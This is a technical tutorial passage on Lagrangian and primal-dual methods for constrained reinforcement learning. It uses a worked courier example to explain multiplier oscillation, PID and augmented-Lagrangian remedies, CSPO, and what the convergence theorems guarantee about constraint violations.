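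Their example is a monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base, where it can never stay for two steps in a row. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task. The optimal multipliers are both 1, which makes every location equally rewarding, so all policies earn the same reward, including one that never leaves the first region.

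When the model is known, the designer can easily break the tie by choosing the courier policy whose cost return equals the limit, 10p = 3. The linear programme does this automatically. The designer can also draw one of the two extreme policies at the start of each run, "always fast" with probability 0.3 and "always slow" otherwise. The expected cost is again 3, but three runs in ten have a cost of 10.

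Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a policy that takes the current values of the multipliers as an input, and they keep updating the multipliers after training. A multiplier rises while the agent is behind on a requirement and falls while it is ahead, which makes the agent switch between policies. In their simulation of the monitoring task, the agent alternated between a policy of always leaving a region and one of always staying there. Neither policy is feasible by itself, but over the whole run the agent spent the required third of its time in the region.

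## Lagrangian methods: adjusting penalty weights during training

With a fixed penalty weight, the courier always delivers fast or always delivers slowly, and without a model of the environment the designer can't calculate the right weight in advance. Lagrangian methods start from a guess and correct it during training. The weight, called the multiplier, rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, call this perhaps the most commonly used algorithm in constrained reinforcement learning. The method needs only a few extra lines of code. Its main weakness is that the multiplier rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit.

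### One pass through the loop

Each pass has four steps:

1. The agent collects a batch of data with its current policy.
2. The program estimates a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c for each action in the batch.
3. It updates the policy so that actions with a high combined advantage, A_r − λA_c, become more likely.
4. It adjusts the multiplier by the rule that OmniSafe also uses:

λ ← max(0, λ + step × (J_c(π) − b))

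Suppose the courier goes fast with probability p = 0.5 and the multiplier is 0.4. "Fast" has a reward advantage of 0.3 and a cost advantage of 0.5, so its combined advantage is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the policy update raises p. The cost return was 5, which is 2 above the limit, so with a step of 0.1 the multiplier rises to 0.6. If the multiplier reached 0.8, the combined advantage would be −0.1 and p would start to fall.

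Step 4 is gradient descent on the dual function d(λ). Kushwaha and colleagues give its slope as b − J_c(π), where π is the best policy for the current λ. In practice, the policy is only partly trained when the program updates λ, so the updates follow this slope only roughly.

Like OmniSafe, many programs base step 4 on actual episode costs rather than on the value network's predictions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that when the multiplier depended on this network, the network's errors were enough to keep the agent from learning safe policies. If the network underestimates every cost by the same amount, it can still rank actions correctly, which is all step 3 requires, but step 4 will enforce the wrong limit.

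Lagrangian methods can also set weights unrelated to safety costs. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study training methods that add a weighted robustness term to the objective, so that small disturbances to the agent's observations do less damage. Their own method sets a minimum for the worst-case return and adjusts the weight during training to meet it.

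### Early deep versions: RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced RCPO, an early Lagrangian method for neural networks. At every step, RCPO subtracts the multiplier times the cost, λc, from the reward, and it trains a single value network on the result. The constraint need not be a discounted sum. In the paper's robot experiments, it is a limit on the average torque (turning force) of the motors. RCPO uses the discounted penalty to update the policy, but updates the multiplier using the original constraint, measured on actual runs. The convergence proof assumes that the value network learns fastest and the multiplier slowest, and that every local minimum of the discounted penalty satisfies the original constraint.

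Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with fixed penalty weights on six simulated robots, with a torque limit of 25%. Three of the robots show the range of outcomes (torque first, then reward):

| Penalty weight | Swimmer | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4%, 94.4 | 37.8%, 2,989.5 | 24.6%, 3,364.1 |
| 0.1 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.6%, 823.5 |
| 100 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 17.8%, 266.1 |
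| RCPO | 24.0%, 72.7 | 26.7%, 1,547.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |

A fixed weight of 0.1 was too small for the swimmer and so large for the half-cheetah that it earned no reward. RCPO found a workable weight for both, although the half-cheetah ended slightly over the limit. On the walker, RCPO earned only 592, whereas training without any penalty earned 3,364 and still met the limit. The comparison also doesn't show how well a carefully chosen fixed weight would have done, because the non-zero weights tested (0.00001, 0.1 and 100) were at least a factor of a thousand apart.

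RCPO's value network has to relearn its predictions whenever λ changes, since λ is part of the reward it predicts. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by training separate value networks for reward and cost and combining them only in the policy update. PPO-Lagrangian works the same way, running PPO on the combined advantage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium with making PPO-Lagrangian a popular baseline.

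A large multiplier also makes the policy update itself larger, which can destabilise learning. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the objective by 1 + λ:

(J_r(π) − λJ_c(π)) / (1 + λ)

Dividing the objective by 1 + λ gives reward and cost weights of 0.1 and 0.9 at λ = 9, instead of 1 and 9. This doesn't change which policy is best for a given λ.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

The courier example shows what can go wrong even with exact measurements. Suppose that before each multiplier update the courier finds the best policy for the current λ, with ties going to "slow". A step of 0.1 then adds 0.7 to the multiplier after "always fast", which has a cost of 10, and subtracts 0.3 after "always slow", which has a cost of 0. From λ = 0.4, training goes as follows:

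| Update | λ | Policy | Cost return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | fast | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | slow | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | slow | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | fast | 10 |
| 5 | 1.2 | slow | 0 |
| 6 | 0.9 | slow | 0 |
| 7 | 0.6 | slow | 0 |
| 8 | 0.3 | fast | 10 |
| 9 | 1.0 | slow | 0 |
| 10 | 0.7 | slow | 0 |

The multiplier then returns to 0.4 and the cycle repeats forever. Over the ten updates, the average cost return is 3 and the average reward return is 5.8, the same as for the best feasible policy. But no single policy in the cycle has these values, and many convergence proofs cover only the average. A user who keeps the last iterate gets a courier that either breaks the limit by a wide margin or never goes fast, depending on when training stops.

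Even with a smaller step of 0.01, the cost still jumps between 10 and 0, although the multiplier eventually stays between 0.57 and 0.67. This is because the courier's dual function is V-shaped, with a slope of −7 to the left of 0.6 and 3 to the right. Gradient descent usually slows down near a minimum because the slope flattens out, but here the slope stays the same on each side right up to the minimum.

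The multiplier's best response is also all-or-nothing. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so its minimum is at λ = 0 if the cost is below the limit and at the largest permitted λ if the cost is above it. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call this a "bang-bang" response in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and note that rewarding the policy for randomness does not remove it. Small steps keep the multiplier from jumping to either extreme, but they also delay its adjustment.

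A neural-network policy changes gradually, so its cost swings more smoothly than the courier's. The multiplier still lags behind the cost because it keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit. It peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit, and the high penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit. Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern with a simulated four-legged robot, where the multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. In most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried, the cost oscillated or overshot the limit and was slow to come back down.

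A long violation makes the delay worse. Suppose the courier's network takes twenty updates to react, and the courier delivers fast throughout. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier climbs from 0 to 14. Even if the courier then switches to "slow" at once, the multiplier takes another 45 updates to drop below 0.6, where fast deliveries become worthwhile again. Capping the multiplier at 10/3, the bound that follows from strict feasibility, reduces the 45 updates to ten.

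Whether the swings die out depends on the shape of the returns. Stooke and colleagues build on an analysis by Platt and Barr from 1988, which treats training as an oscillator with the damping matrix

A = −∇²J_r + λ∇²J_c

Here ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the policy's parameters. If A is positive definite, which roughly means that the objective curves downward in every direction, the swings fade and training settles at the limit. If the program adjusts the courier's p directly, both returns are linear in p, so A is zero and the swings never fade.

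### PID control of the multiplier

In engineering terms, the loop is a controller that tries to hold a measured quantity, the cost, at or below a set level. The usual multiplier rule is integral control, because it adds up past violations. Stooke and colleagues add two terms that are common in industrial controllers, one proportional to the current violation and one that responds to its rate of change. After each batch, their PID (proportional–integral–derivative) method computes

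Δ = J_c(π) − b

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

D = max(0, J_c(π) − previous J_c)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

The user picks the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary multiplier update with K_I as its step size.

Suppose all three gains are 0.1, the courier's cost has just risen from 4 to 5, and I is now 6. The multiplier is then 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.9. If the next policy has a cost of 3, the first and last terms become zero and the multiplier falls to 0.6. Integral control alone would have given 0.6 both times, so the courier would have had no extra incentive to slow down while it was over the limit. The controller still needs the integral term, because it is the only term that can supply the 0.6 when the cost is at the limit.

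The proportional term increases the damping. The derivative term acts when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit. It has no effect when the cost is falling, so it never slows a recovery. Both terms amplify noise in the measured cost, so Stooke and colleagues smooth the inputs to both.

Their experiments on four Safety Gym tasks support the theory. For most values of K_I, adding a proportional term reduced the total violation over training. Raising K_I without this term also suppressed the swings in cost, but eventually reduced the reward. At K_I = 0.1, the multiplier swung between extremes, so the robot's objective changed sharply from one update to the next. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the robot kept learning its task. In the paper's example, adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

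PID control relies on the policy changing gradually. If the courier fully optimised its policy after each multiplier update, its cost would still be 10 or 0, whatever the update rule.

Later measurements of PID control are more mixed. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) measured how many 20,000-step epochs each method took to get back under the limit after a violation. PID control recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of nine tasks, but it also had more violations on seven of nine. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) argues that PID gains need retuning for each environment. It replaces PID with active disturbance rejection control, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and claims stable training without manual tuning.

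### The augmented Lagrangian

Another remedy changes the policy's objective. Let g = J_c(π) − b be the excess cost, and write [x]₊ for max(0, x). For a penalty parameter κ > 0, which is unrelated to the safety margin κ used earlier, the augmented Lagrangian method maximises

J_r(π) − [λ + κg]₊² / (2κ)

and then sets λ ← [λ + κg]₊. (The full expression also contains λ²/(2κ), which doesn't affect the choice of policy.) Differentiating the penalty shows that the effective weight on cost is [λ + κg]₊. This is similar to a proportional term plus an integral term, but with an important difference. A PID controller fixes λ from the last measured cost and holds it there while the policy changes. Here the weight increases as soon as the policy becomes more costly, within the same round of optimisation.

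For the courier, take κ = 1 and start from λ = 0. For p above 0.3, the objective is

4 + 6p − (10p − 3)²/2

Its derivative is 6 − 10(10p − 3), which is zero at p = 0.36, so the first solution has a cost of 3.6. The multiplier update gives λ = 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, and the next solution satisfies 6 = 10(0.6 + g), so g = 0 and the cost is exactly 3. Further updates change neither λ nor the solution. The squared term breaks the ordinary Lagrangian's tie at λ = 0.6 because the weight rises as the agent goes fast more often and equals 0.6 only at p = 0.3.

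The courier needs only one correction because its best reward rises with the limit at a constant rate. Other problems and other versions of the method generally need more. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, move the multiplier by κg/2 when a constraint is violated. This smaller step would halve the courier's excess cost each time, giving costs of 3.6, 3.3, 3.15 and so on. In their test on a small grid world, the policies from an ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating, while those from their method approached the best reward smoothly and settled within the constraints.

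The method is harder to use with neural networks. The policy is effectively trained to maximise a per-step reward of r − [λ + κg]₊c, which depends on the policy's own total cost. This reward changes as the policy learns, so the program has to keep estimating the total cost. The problem is also not concave in the policy, so an algorithm such as PPO may only solve it approximately.

As κ approaches zero, the method reduces to the ordinary Lagrangian, while a very large κ makes the optimisation numerically difficult. Belouadah and colleagues object that κ sets both the strength of the correction and the size of the multiplier update, which can make the multiplier grow too fast and oscillate when costs are noisy. In the courier example, underestimating the first cost by 0.6 would leave the multiplier at 0, and overestimating it by 0.6 would raise it to 1.2, twice the correct value.

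### CSPO: scaling the correction by the constraint gradient

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), proposed by Belouadah and colleagues, separates these two jobs. The multiplier has its own learning rate, and a squared penalty handles violations. The strength of this penalty depends on how sharply the cost changes with the policy's parameters.

The starting point is the smallest change in the parameters θ that would bring a violating policy back to the limit, assuming that the cost changes at a constant rate:

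Δθ = −(g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

The step has length g/‖∇g‖, where g is the excess cost and ∇g is its gradient. The policy therefore has to move further when the cost is flat than when it is steep, where a long step would overshoot. For a courier at p = 0.5, the excess is 2 and the slope is 10, so p has to fall by 0.2. Because cost estimates are noisy, CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α of the excess at each step. With α = 0.3, the target is p = 0.44.

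CSPO doesn't apply this step directly. It builds it into an objective, and then uses PPO-style clipped estimates to maximise

J_r(π) − λg − (α/2) w [g]₊², with w = 1/(‖∇g‖² + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The effective weight on cost is λ + αw[g]₊. The second part acts at once when a violation occurs, while λ adjusts more slowly. Below the limit the second part is zero, so it doesn't change which feasible policies are optimal. In contrast, the augmented Lagrangian already penalises policies slightly below the limit whenever λ is positive. CSPO becomes PPO-Lagrangian at α = 0, and computing w takes one extra gradient calculation per iteration.

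The correction can be too weak to outweigh the reward. At p = 0.5 and α = 0.3, the courier's extra weight is 0.3 × 2/100 = 0.006, far below the 0.6 that balances reward and cost. If the program controlled p through a parameter with one hundredth of the effect, w would be 10,000 times larger and the extra weight would be 60. The strength of the correction therefore depends partly on how the network represents the policy, which may be one reason α needs tuning. Belouadah and colleagues also keep w between fixed bounds and average it over time, because raw gradient estimates are noisy.

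In their tests, CSPO returned to the limit faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks, for example in 3.1 epochs instead of 7.1 for a simple robot navigating to a goal. Gradient scaling does not explain all of the improvement, because APPO, an earlier method with a squared penalty but no such scaling, was nearly as fast on several tasks and faster than CSPO on three. There is better evidence that the scaling makes CSPO more cautious where the cost is steep, as intended. With a simulated humanoid, CSPO took 6.2 epochs to recover in steep regions and 2.3 in flat ones.

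Belouadah and colleagues name two limitations of CSPO. It needs accurate cost gradients, but these can be noisy if costs are rare or change abruptly. It also adds a setting, α, whose best value depends on the task. They used 0.85 for locomotion, where they expected sudden, large violations, and 0.3 for navigation. They also tried setting α automatically to the excess cost divided by the limit, capped at 1. This kept to the limit about as well as a well-chosen fixed value but did not consistently improve reward.

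### Starting values, learning rates and reward scale

The initial multiplier mainly affects early training, though the effect sometimes persists. *Safety-Gymnasium* notes that a high value makes exploration safer but can keep the agent from completing its task, while a low one delays safe behaviour. Belouadah and colleagues found that even CSPO ended with lower returns and left some of its cost budget unused when the multiplier started at 0.1, whereas starting values from 0.001 to 0.05 led to similar results. PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive, with high starting values often making it too cautious and low ones sometimes causing long violations or oscillations.

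The multiplier's learning rate is harder to choose. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found Lagrangian methods sensitive to it and used a rate of 0.00001, while Belouadah and colleagues used 0.035 for PPO-Lagrangian. These rates aren't directly comparable because programs differ in cost scale and in how often they update the multiplier.

The optimiser also affects how quickly λ rises. In *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), the standard PPO-Lagrangian update passes the excess cost to Adam, a common optimiser that rescales its steps by the size of recent gradients. If the excess cost is 35 and the learning rate is 0.035, the plain rule raises λ by about 1.2 in one update. Adam's first step is about 0.035, and would be the same if the excess were 1. Starting from 0.001, λ takes about 17 updates to reach 0.6 with Adam, even if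 the cost stays above the limit throughout.

*Safety-Gymnasium* warns that high learning rates for the multiplier cause excessive oscillation, whereas Stooke and colleagues found that the swings in cost became smaller and shorter as the learning rate, K_I, increased. This apparent contradiction may be partly because the multiplier can oscillate when the cost does not. In Stooke and colleagues' runs with a high K_I, the cost was steady but the multiplier fluctuated wildly and the reward suffered, a problem that a plot of the cost alone would not have shown.

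Reward scale affects all these settings. Tessler and colleagues describe RCPO as invariant to the scale of the reward, but this is true at most of the solution, not of the training that leads to it. If every reward is ten times larger, the courier's correct multiplier rises from 0.6 to 6 and takes much longer to reach at the same learning rate. To reproduce the original training run, the user would have to increase the initial multiplier and all the controller gains tenfold.

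Stooke and colleagues propose a normalisation that makes this unnecessary. They multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradient lengths:

β = ‖∇J_r‖ / ‖∇J_c‖

For the courier, the gradients with respect to p are 6 and 10, so β = 0.6 and the two sides balance at λ = 1. Making rewards ten times larger raises β to 6 but leaves the balance at λ = 1, so 1 is a natural starting value for λ. In a navigation task with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, training was nearly identical across the three scales with the normalisation but differed greatly without it. The normalisation does not set the gains, which Stooke and colleagues tuned by hand.

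## What convergence guarantees promise about violations

In the ten-update cycle described above, the courier's average cost return was exactly 3, yet three of its ten policies went fast every time, at a cost of 10. That run would be a success by the standard of many convergence theorems. To know what a theorem guarantees about violations, a reader has to check which policies it covers.

### Net and strong violation

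Suppose training visits the policies π_1, …, π_T. There are two ways to add up their violations of a limit b, with [x]₊ again standing for max(0, x):

net violation = [ Σ_t (J_c(π_t) − b) ]₊

strong violation = Σ_t [ J_c(π_t) − b ]₊

In the net violation, policies below the limit offset policies above it. In each cycle, the courier's three fast policies exceed the limit by 7 each and its seven slow policies stay below it by 3 each. Both total 21, so the net violation is zero. The strong violation includes only the amounts above the limit, so it grows by 21 with every cycle.

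Most guarantees for primal-dual methods concern the net violation. For example, *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (Jain, Vaswani and colleagues, 2022) defines the average constraint violation as the net violation divided by T. If a theorem instead shows that the strong violation grows more slowly than T, large breaches must become rare, although any particular policy may still breach the limit badly.

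A last-iterate guarantee bounds J_c(π_T) − b for the final policy, which is the one the user keeps. It doesn't limit violations earlier in training, so a courier that goes fast for a million updates and then settles at p = 0.3 satisfies it. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but an agent that learns in the real world needs a guarantee for every policy during training.

A user can apply an average guarantee directly by storing all the policies and drawing one at random for each run. Lu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of memory and that the policy drawn may violate the constraints badly. They note that in practice people deploy the last policy, which the guarantee does not cover.

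### An average guarantee for natural policy gradients

The natural policy gradient rescales the ordinary gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. For a policy with one parameter per state-action pair, Ding and colleagues show that it multiplies each action's probability by

exp( step × (A_r − λA_c) / (1 − γ) )

and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The multiplier follows the usual rule, with a cap of 2/((1 − γ)ξ), where ξ is the margin from strict feasibility.

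With rewards and costs between 0 and 1, they prove that after T updates

average reward gap ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)² √T)

average net violation ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)² √T)

The proof requires strict feasibility, finitely many states and actions, and exact returns, which in effect require a known model. The bounds don't grow with the number of states or actions. For a plain policy gradient, the same paper's bound shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4) and is multiplied by the number of states and the number of actions.

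These are worst-case bounds. For the courier, with ξ = 3, the second bound guarantees an average violation below 0.1 only after about 160 million updates. The number of updates actually needed is probably far smaller, but the theorem doesn't provide it.

The step sizes in the theorem also show why it covers only the average. The policy's step is 2 log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, and the multiplier's step is 2(1 − γ)/√T. At p = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, "fast" has a combined advantage of 0.1, and a single update raises p to 0.94. The multiplier barely moves when T is large, and nothing in this scheme prevents the policy from swinging back and forth.

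Each update has to improve the combination J_r − λJ_c at the current λ, but not the reward return or the cost return individually. Ding and colleagues therefore base their proof on the KL divergence between the best feasible policy and the current one. Whenever the current policy's Lagrangian is well below that of the best feasible policy, the update reduces this divergence. The divergence starts at no more than log|A| in each state and cannot fall below zero, so the shortfall in the Lagrangian must be small on average.

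The multiplier updates are gradient steps. A standard argument then allows the proof to replace the changing multipliers with a fixed value C = 2/((1 − γ)ξ), at the price of a small error:

J_r* − J_r(π') + C [J_c(π') − b]₊ ≤ δ

Here δ shrinks as 1/√T, and π' is the policy whose occupancy measure is the average over training. The inequality bounds the violation of π' because extra reward can offset at most half of the penalty. The best reward v(b) is concave in the cost limit b, so each unit of violation adds at most λ* to the reward, and C is at least 2λ*. The violation of π' is therefore at most 2δ/C.

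Jain and colleagues generalise this by proving that the average reward gap and average violation are small whenever the update rules for the policy and the multiplier both have low regret. A rule has low regret if its choices do almost as well in total as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Their own algorithm uses "coin-betting" rules, which have no step sizes to tune. They also show how to find ξ by training once to minimise cost alone.

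### Regularised and optimistic updates

To obtain a guarantee for the last policy, a method has to break the tie at λ*, where every courier policy has the same Lagrangian. The 2023 last-iterate paper by Ding and colleagues does so by adding two terms:

L_τ(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + τ ( H(π) + λ²/2 )

H(π) is the discounted entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are. The policy maximises L_τ while the multiplier minimises it, and τ sets the strength of both terms. For a given λ, the courier's best policy is now

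p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 0.6)/τ))

At τ = 0.08, the value from the paper's experiment, p falls smoothly from 0.78 at λ = 0.5 to 0.22 at λ = 0.7, instead of jumping from 1 to 0. The only resting point is about λ = 0.67 and p = 0.305. The cost return there is 3.05, slightly above the limit, because the extra terms change the problem as well as stabilising it. A smaller τ reduces this error but slows convergence.

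Balancing the two effects requires a τ proportional to ε² and a step size proportional to ε⁴. After a number of updates that grows as 1/ε⁶, up to logarithmic factors, every later policy earns within ε of the best reward and exceeds the limit by at most ε. Halving ε takes about 64 times as many updates, compared with four times for the average guarantee. Ding and colleagues state the result for one constraint and expect it to extend to several. Lu and colleagues, citing later work, say that it covers only one.

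The paper's optimistic method needs no extra terms. Each round uses the previous gradient to predict the next policy and multiplier, then takes the real step with the gradient at the predicted point. Because each update accounts for the predicted change in the other variable, the swings are smaller. The distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor per update, so the number of updates grows only as log²(1/ε). However, the factor depends on the problem, and Lu and colleagues point out that the constants can be unbounded. The proof also assumes that every state is a possible starting state and that all optimal policies have the same state-visit frequencies.

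Ding and colleagues ran the regularised and optimistic methods on a small problem with the same step size of 0.1. The optimistic method hardly oscillated and reached the highest reward, and the regularised method settled at a slightly lower reward. The natural policy gradient method oscillated, and its last policy violated the constraint. PID control hardly oscillated, but its reward was far below the best.

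### Later last-iterate results

The squared penalty in the augmented Lagrangian also breaks the tie. Lu and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², the last policy's reward is within ε of the best and its costs exceed their limits by at most ε, provided that the policy in each round comes close enough to maximising the penalised objective. Their proof uses occupancy measures, in which this objective is concave, although it is not concave in the policy. The steps inside all the rounds together take on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations.

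The theorem does not list strict feasibility as a condition. The omission is plausible for finite problems, because a linear programme with a finite optimum always has finite optimal multipliers, although they may be large. The proof requires every state to be a possible starting state, and Lu and colleagues name the strong dependence on the smallest starting probability as a main limitation.

Continuous states and actions require a different assumption. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, regularise only the multiplier, with strength ω. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier is then the excess cost divided by ω. Substituting it turns the problem into a squared penalty:

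maximise J_r(π) − (1/(2ω)) Σ_i [J_i(π) − b_i]₊²

For the courier, the solution exceeds the limit by 0.6ω, or 0.06 at ω = 0.1. In general, the violation is at most ω times the size of the optimal multipliers, plus four times the remaining optimisation error.

The proof assumes "gradient domination", meaning that the gradient can be small only when the policy is nearly optimal, so training cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum. It also assumes that optimal multipliers exist and leave no duality gap. Strict feasibility and a policy class that contains every stationary policy would ensure this, but a typical neural network does not represent every stationary policy. The method needs no model of the environment. When gradients are estimated from sampled runs, the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶, depending on how strong a form of gradient domination holds.

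The paper's main aim is to deploy a deterministic policy, which many applications require for reliability and traceability. The agent trains with random noise added to its actions or policy parameters, and the user switches the noise off after training. Montenegro and colleagues prove that for certain kinds of noise the result approaches the best deterministic policy. With only two actions, the courier would lose 1.8 of reward by using a deterministic policy. If it could choose any speed x between 0 and 1, with reward 0.4 + 0.6x and cost x, a fixed speed of 0.3 would earn the full 5.8. Montenegro and colleagues report that an earlier method, which learns deterministic policies without such noise, needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁸ samples.

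In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) add deliberate exploration to the regularised method, because estimating gradients is not enough if the agent never visits the states that matter. Their estimates of reward and utility include a bonus for uncertainty, so the agent tries actions it knows little about. For finite problems, they reduce the number of episodes needed from order 1/ε¹⁴ in earlier work to 1/ε⁶. Most of the improvement comes from a cap on the multipliers that doesn't grow as ε shrinks, which permits a τ proportional to ε instead of ε². Any method needs at least order 1/ε² episodes.

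The results also apply to large state spaces if the transitions, rewards and utilities are linear in known features, or if a suitable function class contains all the value functions involved. But the bonus encourages the agent to try actions whose costs it doesn't yet know, so the guarantee doesn't cover violations during training.

The methods have these requirements:

| Method | Policy covered | Known model | Finite table of states | Strict feasibility | Growth with accuracy ε |
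|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient | Average | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1/ε² updates |
| Regularised | Last | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1/ε⁶ updates |
| Optimistic | Last | Yes | Yes | Yes | log²(1/ε) updates |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Last | Yes | Yes | Not listed | 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations |
| Regularised multiplier only | Last | No | No | No, if optimal multipliers exist with no gap | 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε⁶ updates |
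| Regularised, with exploration | Last | No | No, given suitable structure | Yes | 1/ε⁶ episodes for finite problems |

Each entry describes the main theorem. The natural policy gradient, regularised and augmented Lagrangian methods also have versions for policies built on a fixed set of features, with an added error for whatever the features cannot represent.

### Zero violation through a safety margin

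All these theorems allow a violation of up to ε. Tightening the limit from b to b − κ, with κ at least ε, prevents this violation, because a policy that exceeds b − κ by at most ε still satisfies the real limit b.

Ding and colleagues prove this for the average guarantee. If ε is less than half of ξ, a margin proportional to ε is enough for zero average violation, after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². The reward gap stays proportional to ε. Tightening the limit by ε lowers the best achievable reward by at most

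2ε / ((1 − γ)ξ)

For the courier with ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.67, but the actual loss is 0.06, because reward falls by 0.6 for each unit the limit is tightened. With more updates, the margin can shrink towards zero along with the violation bound, and the lost reward then tends to zero too.

A margin on the average cost doesn't guarantee that any single policy is safe, because a courier trained against a limit of 2.9 can still alternate between costs of 0 and 10. The last-iterate paper by Ding and colleagues therefore applies the margin to the final policy, for both the regularised and the optimistic method. In the courier example at τ = 0.08, training against a limit of 2.9 ends at a cost of about 2.95. Halving the margin requires about 64 times as many updates with the regularised method, ignoring logarithmic factors.

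When gradients are estimated, the guarantee is weaker. Montenegro and colleagues bound the expected violation over the randomness of training. Their tightened limit ensures that the cost return is within b on average across training runs, but a single run may still end above b.

### What a known safe policy adds

A margin doesn't prevent violations early in training. A courier that starts at p = 0.5 has a cost return of 5, whatever limit the program uses. If the designer already knows a strictly feasible policy, the program can start from it and fall back on it.

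Suppose the safe policy has a cost return of b − ξ. Before each run, the program draws either the safe policy or an untested one, whose cost return could be as high as 1/(1 − γ). The expected cost stays within the limit as long as the untested policy's share of the runs is at most

ξ / ( 1/(1 − γ) − b + ξ )

For the courier, "always slow" has a margin of 3, so the share is 3/10. The courier can try anything in three runs out of ten and still stay within the limit in expectation throughout training. If the safe policy's margin were 0.1, the share would drop to about 1.4%, and learning would take roughly twenty times as many runs. As the program learns the new policy's actual cost, it can raise the share.

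The safe policy can also be used to correct a finished policy that exceeds the limit b by ε. Using the safe policy in a fraction ε/(ε + ξ) of the runs, and the finished policy in the rest, brings the expected cost down to b. For a courier at p = 0.35, which exceeds the limit by 0.5, this fraction is one seventh. In a finite problem with a known model, averaging the two policies' occupancy measures with the same weights gives a single policy with the same cost return, here p = 0.3.

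Ding and colleagues mention algorithms by Liu and others (2021) and Bai and others (2022) that reach zero violation by the end of training, but those results do not cover infinite state spaces.

### How many samples an exactly feasible policy takes

Finding an exactly feasible policy takes more data than finding an ε-feasible one, and the margin ξ determines how much more. Suppose the designer estimates the transition probabilities of a finite problem accurately enough that every estimated return is within e of the true return, then solves the linear programme.

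If violations of up to ε are acceptable, the designer can loosen the limit in the programme from b to b + e, where e bounds the error in the estimated costs and rewards. The truly best policy then meets the loosened limit despite the estimation error. The solution has a true cost of at most b + 2e and loses at most 2e of reward, so e = ε/2 is accurate enough. The argument doesn't use the margin ξ, so it works even if no policy has a cost strictly below b.

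For exact feasibility, the limit in the programme has to be b − e, so that a policy that passes is certain to respect b. The best policy may now fail the test. The designer can be sure only of the best policy with a true cost of at most b − 2e. Mixing the best policy with one that has margin ξ produces such a policy, at a loss of at most 2e/((1 − γ)ξ). To keep the total loss below ε, the estimates have to be more accurate than before by a factor of

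1 + 1/((1 − γ)ξ)

The number of samples grows with the square of this factor, since halving a sampling error takes four times the data. For the courier with ξ = 3, the square is about 19. With a limit of 0.1, and therefore a margin of at most 0.1, it is about 10,000. These figures assume the worst case, in which tightening the limit reduces reward as much as possible. The courier actually loses 0.6 of reward for each unit the limit is tightened, so about 2.6 times the data would be enough in either case.

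The margin ξ appears in several primal-dual bounds for ε-feasible policies, including the 2/ξ in the natural policy gradient theorem. It appears there because the method uses ξ to cap the multiplier, not because of the difficulty of the task.

### How far the proofs reach for neural networks

None of these theorems covers PPO-Lagrangian as people normally run it. A neural network can't represent every policy, so the duality gap may not be zero, and the value estimates have errors that more updates do not remove.

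Small errors can have large effects. In the general bound from Jain and colleagues, an error of e in the estimated action values adds to the average violation a term of

e × ( (1 + U)/(1 − γ) + U ) / (U − λ*)

where U is the cap on the multiplier. With the cap that they recommend, which is about 6.7 for the courier, this is roughly 14e. An error of 0.01 adds at most 0.14. An error of 0.5, which is 5% of the largest possible cost return, adds up to 6.9, and no courier policy can exceed the limit by more than 7. The guarantee is then almost empty, even though a value network with errors of 5% might be quite usable in practice.

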